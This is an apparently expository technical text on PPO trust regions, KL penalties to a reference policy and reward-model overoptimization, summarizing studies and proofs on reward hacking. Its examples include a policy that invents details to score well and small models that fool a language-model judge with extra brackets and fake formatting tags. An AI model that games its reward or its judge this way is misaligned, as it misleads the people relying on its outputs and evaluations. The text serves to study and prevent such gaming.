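Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) give a numerical example in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*. If the KL at each token is at most 0.0001, the bound for a response of 4,096 tokens is 1,677, although the reward can't exceed 1. For 100 tokens, the bound would be 0.99. Certifying a surrogate gain of 0.1 at 4,096 tokens would require a per-token KL below about 0.000000006.

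They then derive tighter bounds. In one, KL adds up over tokens but total variation grows only with the square root of KL, so the shift in the distribution of the text so far grows more slowly than (t − 1)α. Others use the divergence between the two policies' distributions over whole responses, which can be much smaller than an estimate based on the worst token.

| Bound on the surrogate's error | Growth with length | Value at 4,096 tokens |
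|---|---|---|
| Classical | T² | 1,677 |
| KL added over the preceding tokens | T^1.5 | 35.0 |
| KL of the whole response | T | 8.2 |
| Total variation of the whole response | T | 4.1 |

The last row assumes a total variation of at most 0.005 at any token and 0.05 for the whole response. Li and colleagues describe their guarantee as the first non-vacuous one for long responses, but 4.1 is still more than four times the maximum reward. A much simpler argument gives a tighter bound in this example. If two policies' distributions over complete responses differ by a total variation of 0.05, their average scores on any measure between 0 and 1 can differ by at most 0.05. This holds for true utility as well as for the proxy reward. It limits the average harm an update can do but doesn't show that the update helps.

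### Masking whole responses

The mismatch that concerns Li and colleagues exists even before an update. Usually one program generates the responses and another computes the training gradients, and small numerical differences between them change the token probabilities. In models that route each token to a few specialized subnetworks, such a difference can change the route and reduce a token's probability from 0.9 to 0.001.

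Trust region masking compares the two sets of probabilities at every token. If the KL at any token exceeds a threshold, the algorithm excludes the whole response from the gradient. Excluding only that token would leave the rest of the response in the update, even though later text depends on it.

The theoretical guarantee holds only if the divergence stays below the threshold in every context the model could reach, in which case the mask removes nothing. If this condition fails, the guarantee doesn't apply, however few responses the mask rejects. Li and colleagues accept this and justify masking in two other ways. A high rejection rate reveals that the condition fails, and dropping the most divergent responses makes the gradient less erratic. They also give a separate guarantee that doesn't need the condition, in which a higher rejection rate lowers the guaranteed improvement.

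In the experiments, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics problems became unstable under PPO clipping but stayed stable under masking. Masking worked with a threshold of either 0.05 for the worst token or 0.001 for the average token. Looser thresholds of 0.1 and 0.002 each failed alone but worked together. The 0.05 worst-token threshold is 500 times the value in the numerical example, so these results support masking as an engineering method but not the guarantee. Masking also rejects long responses more often, because they contain more tokens that might exceed the threshold.

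### Replacing the clip with a divergence

Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the ratio is a poor measure of how far the policy has moved. If a token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, the ratio is 100 and PPO clips it, although less than 1% of the total probability has moved. If a token's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80, 19% of the total has moved, but the ratio is about 0.81 and PPO with w = 0.2 does not clip it. Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization (DPPO), the method they propose, blocks an update that would push the policy further away when the estimated divergence already exceeds a limit. The simplest estimate is the absolute change in the sampled token's probability.

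Qi and colleagues trained a small model on 1,460 problems it could already solve, so a stable method should approach 100% accuracy. Methods without a trust region collapsed even at very low learning rates, while DPPO came close to 100%. Training also collapsed when they measured divergence from probabilities recomputed by the training program instead of from the policy that had generated the responses. The instability came from at most 0.5% of updates, which were updates on wrong answers that lowered a token's probability by more than 0.5.

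*Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the ratio but widens its allowed range for correct answers to problems that the model rarely solves. On the 2024 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition, this raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's success rate from 41.3% with a fixed range to 44.0%. The wider range would also apply to wrong answers that the verifier mistakenly accepts on hard problems.

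Cai, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization*, prove a version of the TRPO bound for a broad family of divergences and treat existing methods as different ways of estimating these divergences. They compared twelve combinations, including the standard method, on one 8-billion-parameter model.

| Quantity limited for each sampled token | Mathematics average | Coding average |
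|---|---|---|
| Ratio, from 0.8 to 1.2 (standard clipping) | 27.7 | 52.4 |
| Ratio, from 0.8 to about 1.26 | 34.6 | 54.3 |
| Absolute change in probability (DPPO) | 39.0 | 53.8 |
| Log-ratio multiplied by the old probability | 41.5 | 59.7 |

Cai and colleagues set the limits by a common formula instead of tuning each method, so the ranking may not hold elsewhere. But the gain over standard clipping is large in mathematics, and Qi and colleagues report a similar advantage for DPPO on several models.

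Much of this gain seems to come from loosening the limit on rare tokens. Qi and colleagues found that removing the clip for tokens with a probability below 0.1 made training considerably more efficient. Under the last rule in the table, with the limit of about 0.22 that Cai and colleagues use, a token that starts below roughly 9% can rise to certainty without reaching the limit. Only a separate cap of 10 on the ratio still restrains it. The looser limit helps a model discover unusual reasoning steps that lead to correct answers, but it makes a wrong reward harder to contain, because it gives the most freedom to behaviour that the earlier policy almost never showed. Qi and colleagues also trained with a learned reward model, and DPPO reached higher reward scores than the standard method. However, any more effective optimizer would raise this proxy score, whether or not the answers were better.

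### How small updates add up

These methods all measure each update from a recent policy, so none limits the distance from the initial policy. Suppose a policy chooses the second of two actions 1% of the time, and every update raises that probability as far as a KL of 0.01 nats allows, measured in TRPO's direction.

| Updates | Probability of the second action | Sum of the KL steps | KL from the first policy |
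|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 21% | 0.05 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 54% | 0.10 | 0.72 |
| 15 | 85% | 0.15 | 1.8 |
| 20 | 99.6% | 0.20 | 5.5 |

After 20 updates the policy has almost completely reversed its behaviour, although every update stayed within the limit. The last column grows much faster than the sum of the steps because KL behaves like a squared distance when changes are small, so doubling the distance roughly quadruples the KL. For the same reason, a limit a hundred times smaller (0.0001 nats) would make the reversal take only ten times as many updates, about 200. Schulman and colleagues ran 500 iterations for their Atari games.

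This drift is the purpose of training when the reward is right, but containing it when the reward is wrong requires a limit that stays in place across updates, such as CPO's cost limit or a penalty for distance from a fixed reference policy.

### Successive repairs

An executor that compares each repair only with the latest version of the plan allows the same kind of drift. A count of edits is easier to control than KL, because the total distance from the original plan can't exceed the sum of the edits in each repair. But percentage changes compound, so if each repair can raise the price by up to 5%, ten repairs can raise it by 63%. The executor should therefore keep the approved plan and compare every repaired plan with it, with fixed limits on things like the total price and the return date.

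The derivation of the TRPO bound also suggests that the executor should check the complete plan after every repair. The surrogate objective scores each change as if the old policy made every other decision, so it misses the effects of two changes together. Repairs can interact in the same way. A later flight and an earlier museum booking may each fit the rest of the original plan, but the traveller can't use both. Ten changes form 45 pairs that could conflict. A language model's trainer has to estimate such effects from samples, but an executor can often check the whole plan directly.

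A day without trouble is evidence that a repaired plan works, but not that the traveller would have accepted it. Once the traveller has approved the current version, the executor can start counting changes from there.

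## The KL penalty to a fixed reference policy in language-model training

The KL penalty in RLHF addresses the drift that trust regions allow, because it measures distance from a fixed reference policy. Many runs use both constraints. PPO's clipping restrains each step, and with the penalty, moving further from the reference policy improves the objective only if the gain in reward exceeds the increase in the penalty.

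### How RLHF works

Reinforcement learning from human feedback has three steps.

1. Developers fine-tune a pretrained model on example answers. A frozen copy of the result serves as the reference policy π₀.
2. The model writes several responses to each prompt, and people choose the one they prefer. The developers train a reward model r to predict these choices.
3. Starting from π₀, a reinforcement-learning algorithm such as PPO trains the policy π to write responses that score well.

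Most reward models assume that people prefer response A to response B with probability 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))), where r is the reward. Under this assumption, people choose A 73% of the time when its reward is one point higher than B's, and 88% of the time when it is two points higher.

The penalty enters in step 3, where the reward for response y to prompt x becomes

$$R(x,y)=r(x,y)-\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_0(y|x)}.$$

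If the policy is 100 times as likely as the reference policy to write a response, the penalty reduces that response's reward by 4.6β. The average penalty over the policy's own responses is β times the KL divergence from the reference policy, measured over whole responses. Calculating the penalty requires no further human judgement, only the probabilities from the frozen reference policy.

### Origins and the choice of β

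Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) used this penalty in *Sequence Tutor* to improve a neural network that composed melodies. The network had learned from existing music to predict the next note, but its tunes wandered and repeated notes too often. They rewarded it for following rules of music theory and penalized KL divergence from a fixed copy of the original network. An earlier method had measured divergence from the previous iteration's policy, much as trust regions do. Jaques and colleagues used the fixed copy instead because hand-written rewards are often untrustworthy, and the copy preserved what the network had learned from real music.

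Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the penalty to a language model trained on human choices. They used it to keep responses varied and to keep the policy in the range where the reward model is valid. In their tasks on writing style, the penalty also supplied part of the goal, because they asked people to judge only the style and relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. An approved plan can likewise supply part of an executor's goal, since it may reflect preferences that nobody wrote into the checks.

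Runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL values, which made them hard to compare. In some experiments, Ziegler and colleagues therefore adjusted β during training to reach a target KL:

$$e=\mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{KL}-\mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}},\,-0.2,\,0.2\right),\qquad \beta_{\text{new}}=\beta\,(1+0.1\,e).$$

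With a target of 8 nats, a policy at 8.4 nats is 5% over, so β rises by 0.5%. A policy at 10 nats is 25% over, but the formula limits the error to 20%, so β rises by 2%. Doubling β therefore takes about 35 adjustments, and in the meantime the policy can overshoot. If the policy is below the target, β falls and the policy moves further from the reference, even if the extra distance only helps it exploit the reward model. The target therefore differs from a KL budget, which a policy may stay below.

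Developers have mostly chosen β by trial and error. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) describes choosing it ad hoc to reach a KL range that seemed reasonable, and using 0.02 for most runs. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), human ratings were poor at both 0 and 2 and best at around 0.01 to 0.02. These values don't transfer to other reward models, because multiplying all rewards by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten. The best β also depends on the quality of the reward model. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) reports that performance fell sharply as β shrank when the reward model had 13 billion parameters, while training with a 70-billion-parameter reward model still worked at a smaller β and gave better results there.

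### The optimal policy

The penalized objective has an exact solution. For a single prompt, training maximizes

$$J(\pi)=\sum_y\pi(y)\,r(y)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_0).$$

Define a new policy by reweighting the reference policy:

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_y\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β ln(π\*(y)/π₀(y)) + β ln Z. Substituting this into J cancels π₀ and leaves

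$$J(\pi)=\beta\ln Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi^*).$$

The first term doesn't depend on π, and the KL divergence is zero only when π equals π\*, so π\* is the only optimal policy.

Suppose a traveller asks which museums are open on Monday, and the language model has three possible responses. One is long and contains invented details, and the reward model scores it too highly because those details make it look thorough.

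| Response | Proxy reward | True utility | Reference policy | Optimum, β = 1 | Optimum, β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief and correct | 1 | 1 | 90% | 75.7% | 0.5% |
| Complete and correct | 2 | 2 | 9.9% | 22.6% | 3.2% |
| Long, with invented details | 4 | 0 | 0.1% | 1.7% | 96.3% |
| *Average proxy reward* | | | 1.10 | 1.28 | 3.92 |
| *Average true utility* | | | 1.10 | 1.21 | 0.07 |
| *KL from reference (nats)* | | | 0 | 0.10 | 6.55 |

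With β = 1, the policy shifts mainly towards the complete answer, and true utility rises. With β = 0.25, the policy almost always invents details. The reweighting is exponential, so dividing β by four here multiplies the KL divergence by more than sixty.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that this formula has the form of Bayes' rule. The reference policy is the prior, e^(r/β) is the likelihood, and the optimal policy is the posterior. Without the penalty, the optimal policy would give all its probability to the response with the highest reward. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse, and it would happen even if the reward were perfectly accurate. They conclude that the penalty is an essential part of the objective, because people want a language model to keep producing varied text.

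In the Bayesian reading, β determines how much weight the evidence gets. Halving β squares the likelihood, as if a second, independent source had given the same scores, so any error in the reward model's score for a response also counts twice. The reading doesn't determine how much weight the reward model deserves, and Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that it offers little guidance on such settings. It does distinguish training that fails because the target distribution is wrong from training that fails because the algorithm doesn't reach the target.

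### Measuring the rise and fall of true reward

To see when the penalty is too weak, a developer needs true scores throughout training, which are expensive to collect from people. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels, and then optimized policies against the proxies while tracking the gold score.

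They optimized in two ways, with PPO and with best-of-n sampling. Best-of-n leaves the policy's parameters alone. It draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. To calculate its KL divergence, let u be the probability that a fresh response from the reference policy scores lower than a given one. Selection multiplies that response's probability by n·u^(n−1), and averaging the logarithm of this factor over the selected responses gives

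$$\mathrm{KL}_{\text{best-of-}n}=\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n},$$

assuming that no two responses tie. For n = 1,000 this is about 5.9 nats.

The gold score first rose and then fell under both methods. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. The best fits for the gold score, relative to its starting level, were

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\ln d).$$

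The coefficients a and b differ between the methods and depend on the reward model. Under the best-of-n formula, the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, which is four times the KL. Under the RL formula, it returns to its starting level at about 7.4 times the KL of the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it still predicted the gold score well when they tested it up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats.

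One of their prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 responses by proxy score was "A sponge", which scored 0.23 on the proxy and 0.48 on the gold model. The best of 100 was a description of a tornado, which scored 0.90 on the proxy and −0.34 on the gold model. The best of 30,000 was a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55. The smooth curves are averages over many prompts, and the gold score on a single prompt can fall and then rise again, as it did here.

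Part of the gap between proxy and gold scores comes from noise. If the proxy equals the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise of the same variance, half of any gain in the proxy score is a gain in the gold score. Such noise makes gains smaller than they look but never makes the gold score fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the policy producing responses unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the training data, so the proxy keeps rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping. Unbounded reward errors can also stop the proxy score from tracking the gold score.

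Larger proxies allowed more optimization before the decline. Policy size made little difference, and policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the RL formula also fits methods that learn directly from preference pairs, without a separate reward model. It measured success by how often GPT-4 preferred the responses.

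The gold model is itself a reward model from the same family as the proxies, so these experiments leave out any mismatch between human choices and what people really want. Gao and colleagues also caution that their policies were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and that the curves may not hold for policies that can.

### What the penalty added

Gao and colleagues ran most of their RL experiments with no KL penalty. Adding one did not change the gold score at a given KL, but training settled at a smaller KL, much as if they had stopped it early. The penalty also raised the proxy score at a given KL, which widened the gap between proxy and gold. They warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings, and that PPO already restrains the policy by limiting each step.

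If the result holds, the penalty affects how far the policy moves from the reference but doesn't improve the gold score at any given distance. A developer still has to know the distance at which the gold score peaks, and can't tell this from the proxy score, which keeps rising after the gold score has started to fall.

The peak also depends on the method, because the same KL can reflect different amounts of optimization. RL used far more KL than best-of-n for a similar gain. Policies with equal KL can also carry very different risks. Best-of-n can't multiply any response's probability by more than n, so with n = 1,000, a one-in-a-million response appears at most about once in a thousand outputs. A policy limited only to the same KL, 5.9 nats, could give that response a probability of 48%.

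### How much KL the preference data support

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how the KL budget should depend on the number of human comparisons. In their model, the true rewards of the possible responses are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. A policy within K nats of the reference, trained on M comparisons, can then gain at most

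$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}},$$

where p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Increasing K beyond roughly ln(pM) can't raise this limit, because the comparisons don't contain enough information to identify better responses. The useful budget therefore grows very slowly with data. Ten times as many comparisons justify only 2.3 more nats.

To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and up to 300,000 comparisons. They report that the square-root-of-logarithm formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the gold score and fitted better than the alternatives they tried.

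With the signs switched, the same proof shows that true reward can't fall by more than the K term, σ√(2K), however bad the proxy is. For K = 0.02 the limit is 0.2σ, which is a useful guarantee. For K = 8 it is 4σ, so the average response could be about as bad as the worst one in 30,000 from the reference policy. The guarantee also requires true reward to have thin tails under the reference policy, as a normal distribution does.

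### Resetting the reference policy

The formula for the optimal policy also predicts what should happen when developers periodically reset the reference policy to a recent snapshot. After one round the optimum is proportional to π₀e^(r/β). The next round uses that as its reference and multiplies by e^(r/β) again. After k rounds the result is

$$\pi_k(y)\propto\pi_0(y)\,e^{k\,r(y)/\beta},$$

which is also the optimum of a single run with the penalty β/k. In the museum example, four rounds at β = 1 would lead to the last column of the table, where the policy invents details 96% of the time. In Bayesian terms, resetting counts the same evidence k times.

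*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) tested this prediction on summarizing Reddit posts, again with a gold reward model as the truth. It compared β = 0.3 with resets every 200 steps against β = 0.06 without resets, which should match after five rounds. At step 1,200 the proxy rewards were similar, but the gold reward was significantly higher with resets.

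The table gives the share of summaries that the gold model preferred to a reference summary.

| Model | Before RL | Fixed reference | With resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion parameters | 17.8% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 25.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | 16.4% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 28.1% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

A weaker penalty doesn't explain the improvement. On the smaller Pythia model, no constant β matched the results of resetting the reference. Keeping the original reference and lowering β to β/k in round k helped, but didn't match the resets either.

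Ackermann and colleagues attribute the difference to the path training takes, which the formula for the optimum leaves out. After each reset, the proxy reward rises quickly and then levels off. If training continues past that point, the gradient shrinks and the policy settles in a flatter region, where small changes to its parameters barely affect the reward. At the same time, the reward model's errors on the policy's responses fall. The next round therefore starts where the proxy is more accurate, and the new reference keeps the policy near that region.

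A proxy reward may be more accurate where it is flat, because responses that mean nearly the same thing should have similar true rewards. A proxy that scores two such responses very differently must be wrong about at least one of them, so a policy on a sharp peak of the proxy is probably exploiting an error. Ackermann and colleagues prove a version of this argument for continuous actions with normally distributed noise. The proof doesn't directly cover language models, which choose discrete tokens. It also doesn't rule out regions where the proxy is flat but wrong, such as when a reward model gives every confident answer the same high score.

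These results don't show that repeated resets are safe. The theoretical optimum still moves towards the highest proxy reward with every round, and the experiments cover a limited number of rounds with small models. Resetting the reference also adds no information about what people want, as collecting new comparisons would. In Ziegler and colleagues' summarization task, people 71% of the time preferred the policy trained with new comparisons to one whose reward model was trained only on comparisons of the original model's text.

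### Penalizing steep gradients instead of distance

If the benefit comes from flat regions, training can target them directly. Ackermann and colleagues replace the KL penalty with gradient regularization, which subtracts a multiple of the gradient's squared length from the objective. To estimate its effect with little computation, they calculate the gradient, move the parameters slightly in that direction, recalculate it on the same responses, and use the difference between the two gradients.

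The experiments tested this on grade-school mathematics problems with two kinds of reward. One was a fixed rule that compared the final answer with the correct one. The other was a small language-model judge that was given the correct answer but was easy to fool. Both also included points for formatting. The table shows the percentage of test problems that the trained models actually solved.

| Training | Rule, 0.5B model | Rule, 1.5B model | Judge, 0.5B model | Judge, 1.5B model |
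|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 37.5 | 3.0 | 37.5 |
| RL, no constraint | 52.1 | 72.9 | 20.7 | 1.9 |
| RL with KL penalty | 44.2 | 72.4 | 24.2 | 55.5 |
| RL with gradient regularization | 56.2 | 75.7 | 41.0 | 67.8 |

When trained with the judge and no constraint, the larger model, with 1.5 billion parameters, nearly stopped solving problems, and the smaller one learned to fool the judge with excess brackets and invented formatting tags. The KL penalty prevented most of the damage to the larger model. The rule left much less to exploit, and with it the same penalty lowered the smaller model's score by about eight percentage points. Ackermann and colleagues didn't tune β for these tasks, so a better value might have lowered the score less. Still, the results show why some developers use little or no KL penalty when they trust the reward.

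Gradient regularization gave the best result in all four columns, but not in every experiment. Ackermann and colleagues repeated the whole process three times on a general instruction-following task with the 1.5-billion-parameter model. Gradient regularization did best twice, and reference resets did best the third time, when the reward model was most accurate.

### Distance and direction

The KL penalty limits how far a policy moves from the reference policy, but it doesn't ensure that the change is an improvement. If the reference policy assigns equal probability to a good response and a bad one, only the proxy reward can make one more likely than the other. A larger β reduces the effect of the proxy's errors on the policy, along with the effect of everything the proxy scores correctly.

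In the museum example, keeping the invented answer below 0.2% requires a β of about 4.2, which raises the complete answer only from 9.9% to 12.2%. Average true utility peaks at 1.25, with a β of about 0.66, and the policy still gives the invented answer 6% of the time. A policy that always gave the complete answer would score 2. No β achieves this, because the invented answer has the highest proxy reward and any finite β raises its probability relative to both correct answers.

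Doing better requires information about where the proxy is wrong. He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, get this from other reward models when training image generators. A generator rewarded only for legible text can produce readable signs in blurry, noisy pictures. Their method ranks each image under the proxy and under two other reward models, and applies the KL penalty only to the images whose proxy rank most exceeds their average rank under the other two. They report that penalizing about 10% of the images was enough to prevent reward hacking. The method also updates the reference periodically. The method depends on the other models not sharing the proxy's mistakes, since an image that all three overrate escapes the penalty.

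An executor can avoid some of this problem by using its checks only to reject repairs, not to rank them. Korbak and colleagues describe the equivalent target distribution for a language model, in which responses that fail a yes-or-no requirement get probability zero and the rest keep their relative probabilities. The executor can sample from such a distribution by drawing repairs from a trusted planner until one passes. If one proposal in 20 passes, the KL divergence from the planner is ln 20, or 3.0 nats, and every passing repair becomes 20 times as likely. If the planner proposes a particular faulty repair once in 10,000 attempts and the checks miss the fault, this executor would choose it once in 500 repairs, whereas one that searched for the highest-scoring repair could choose it every time.

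## Heavy-tailed reward error: high proxy reward at almost no KL divergence

In the museum example, the policy had to move 6.55 nats from the reference before it invented details almost every time. A KL penalty protects against a faulty reward only if exploiting the fault requires a large move like this. Kwa and colleagues prove that a small move can be enough when the reward's errors are heavy-tailed. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being good once it becomes a target.

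Kwa and colleagues write the proxy reward U of a response as its true utility V plus an error X:

$$U=V+X.$$

Each of these quantities has its own distribution over responses under the reference policy. Training raises the average of U, and the increase can come from V, X or both, depending largely on how common extreme values of X are.

Let F̄(t) be the probability that a quantity exceeds t. Its distribution is heavy-tailed if

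$$\lim_{t\to\infty}e^{at}\,\bar F(t)=\infty\quad\text{for every } a>0,$$

so that F̄(t) eventually exceeds every decaying exponential. A tail of t⁻³ is heavy, while an exponential tail, e⁻ᵗ, and the tail of a normal distribution are light. At t = 100, the first gives a probability of one in a million and the second about 4 in 10⁴⁴.

### Why a large gain can cost almost nothing

Suppose the distribution Q of proxy reward under the reference policy is heavy-tailed with a finite mean. Then for any target M and any ε > 0, there is a distribution P whose mean exceeds M and whose KL divergence from Q is below ε (Theorem 1).

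To prove this, we shift the rewards so that Q has mean zero, and pick a number c and a threshold t > c. We build P by raising the total probability of outcomes above t from F̄(t) to c/t, and lowering the total for all other outcomes to 1 − c/t. Relative probabilities within each group stay the same.

This moves a probability of c/t − F̄(t) from outcomes at or below t to outcomes above it. The average outcome above t is more than t, and the average of the rest is at most zero, because the overall mean is zero. The mean therefore rises by more than

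$$t\left(\frac ct-\bar F(t)\right)=c-t\,\bar F(t).$$

Because Q has a finite mean, tF̄(t) goes to zero as t grows. The gain in the limit is at least c, however high the threshold.

The KL divergence involves only two probability ratios, one for each group:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)=\left(1-\frac ct\right)\ln\frac{1-c/t}{1-\bar F(t)}+\frac ct\ln\frac{c/t}{\bar F(t)}.$$

The first term goes to zero because both probabilities in it approach 1. The second is at most (c/t) ln(1/F̄(t)). Since Q is heavy-tailed, for any a > 0, F̄(t) is greater than e^(−at) once t is large enough, so ln(1/F̄(t)) is less than at and the second term is less than ac. We can make a as small as we like, so the KL divergence goes to zero. To complete the proof, we choose c above M and then a large enough t.

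The construction works because the benefit of moving a unit of probability grows in proportion to t, while the KL divergence it adds grows only like ln(1/F̄(t)). For a tail of t⁻³, the added divergence is about 3 ln t. For an exponential tail it is t, so it grows as fast as the benefit.

The table uses c = 10 and compares two rewards, one with tail t⁻³ (for t ≥ 1) and the other with tail e⁻ᵗ.

| Threshold t | New probability of exceeding t | Gain, tail t⁻³ | KL, tail t⁻³ (nats) | Gain, tail e⁻ᵗ | KL, tail e⁻ᵗ (nats) |
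|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10 | 14.9 | 1.06 | 10 | 9.7 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 15.0 | 0.02 | 10 | 10.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 15.0 | 0.0003 | 10 | 10.0 |

The gain for the heavy tail is 15 rather than 10 because the average outcome above t is 1.5t. The KL divergence at this gain falls towards zero as t rises. For the exponential tail, a gain of 10 comes with a KL divergence of about 10 nats however large t is, and no policy can achieve that gain with less than 7.6 nats.

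No matter how large β is, subtracting β times the KL divergence still leaves some policies with an arbitrarily high penalized reward, since c can be any number. The formula for the optimal policy also fails, because its normalizing constant Z, the average of e^(r/β) under the reference policy, is infinite for every β.

### From rewards to language-model policies

Theorem 1 concerns distributions of reward, whereas a language model's policy assigns probabilities to tokens. Theorem 3 extends the result to policies. It relies on the fact that, in RLHF, adding a token to a text has only one possible outcome and the reward depends only on the finished text.

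The construction multiplies the probability of every complete response by a factor that depends only on whether its reward exceeds t. Responses with the same reward keep their relative probabilities, so the KL divergence between the original and reweighted distributions is the same whether it is computed over responses or over rewards. The new policy samples each token with the probability that the reweighted distribution gives it after the text so far, which reproduces the reweighted distribution exactly.

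A tiny KL divergence over the whole response also means a tiny average per token, so neither kind of limit rules these policies out.

They would also be hard to recognize from their output. With t = 10,000, the policy makes extreme responses a billion times as likely as before, but still produces only one in a thousand responses. Someone who reads 100 responses has about a 10% chance of seeing one. With t = 1,000,000, the chance is 0.1%. Automatically logging rewards would work better, since a score of 10,000 stands out when the average is 1.5.

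### What happens to true utility

The proxy reward rises, but the effect on true utility depends on the tail of V. For any policy P and any λ > 0,

$$\mathbb E_P[V]\le\frac{\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)+\ln\mathbb E_Q\!\left[e^{\lambda V}\right]}{\lambda}.$$

If V is light-tailed, the average of e^(λV) is finite for small enough λ, so a KL budget limits expected utility. The inequality gives no limit when V is heavy-tailed, because that average is then infinite for every λ. Kwa and colleagues also prove that, for light-tailed distributions, the change in the mean goes to zero as the KL divergence does (Theorem 2). For example, if V is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, a divergence of 0.0003 nats can change its mean by at most about 0.024σ.

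Corollary 1 follows from Theorems 2 and 3. If utility is light-tailed and errors make the proxy reward heavy-tailed, then as KL divergence approaches zero, the average proxy reward can grow without limit while average utility approaches a value no higher than the reference policy's.

### Light tails help only if errors are independent

Kwa and colleagues also prove a positive result in Theorem 4. If X and V are independent and light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, then the expected utility of the optimal policy grows without limit as β approaches zero.

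This follows from the formula for the optimal policy, which multiplies the probability of each response by e^(U/β), or e^(V/β) times e^(X/β). When V and X are independent, the second factor doesn't affect the distribution of V, so the policy reaches the same utility as it would with a perfect reward. If V is normal with a standard deviation of 2 and X is normal with a standard deviation of 1, then β = 1 raises the mean of V by 4 and the mean of X by 1. The errors account for a fifth of the 2.5 nats of KL divergence, but they don't reduce utility.

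Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that real reward errors probably aren't independent of utility, and their counterexample shows that some obvious weaker assumptions aren't enough. Let utility V be normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Let the error be normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 2 when V is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of utility, so a developer who tested the reward for bias would find none.

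If we keep only the responses whose proxy reward exceeds 10, a response can pass either because V itself exceeds 10 (probability about 8 in 10²⁴) or because V is between −1 and 1 and the error is large (about 4 in 10 million). Nearly all the responses that pass therefore have ordinary utility. As the threshold rises, average utility tends to 1, not to 0 as Kwa and colleagues state, because within the noisy range a higher V makes it easier to pass. Their main point still holds, since utility stops improving however hard the system selects.

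If the noisy range in the example instead runs from −3 to −1, optimization becomes harmful, because average utility tends to −1, below the reference policy's average of 0. Neither version requires heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues suggest that this kind of dependence explains why Gao and colleagues saw true reward fall.

### Selecting everything above a threshold

Discarding responses below a threshold is a different kind of optimization from training with a KL penalty. An agent that discards responses this way picks at random among acceptable options, like the executor that draws repairs from a trusted planner until one passes.

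Theorem 5 of Kwa and colleagues concerns responses whose proxy reward, the sum of an error X and the true utility V, exceeds a threshold. If X and V are independent, X has a heavy tail of a regular kind and V has a sufficiently lighter one, then the average utility of these responses approaches the average for all responses as the threshold rises. Suppose X exceeds t with probability t⁻³, V exceeds t with probability t⁻⁵, and the threshold is 100. The error exceeds 100 with a probability of one in a million, and utility does so with a probability of one in 10 billion. The probability that both exceed 50 is about one in 40 trillion. Almost every response that passes the threshold therefore has a huge error and ordinary utility.

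With normal distributions the comparison reverses. If V and X both have a standard deviation of 1, a total of 10 is about 70 billion times as likely to come from a utility of 5 and an error of 5 as from zero utility and an error of 10. High scores therefore usually include high utility. By Theorem 6, average utility rises without limit if the error's tails fall faster than any exponential and V has a finite mean and no upper bound.

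Kwa and colleagues simulated this by drawing up to 65,536 samples and keeping the one with the highest proxy reward. They gave utility twice the standard deviation of the error, except when the error had infinite variance. With normal error, utility rose steadily with the number of samples. With two other families of heavy-tailed error, utility rose and then began to fall at about 100 to 1,000 samples in five of six combinations. In the sixth, utility peaked near the end of the range. When the error had infinite variance, utility never rose significantly above zero.

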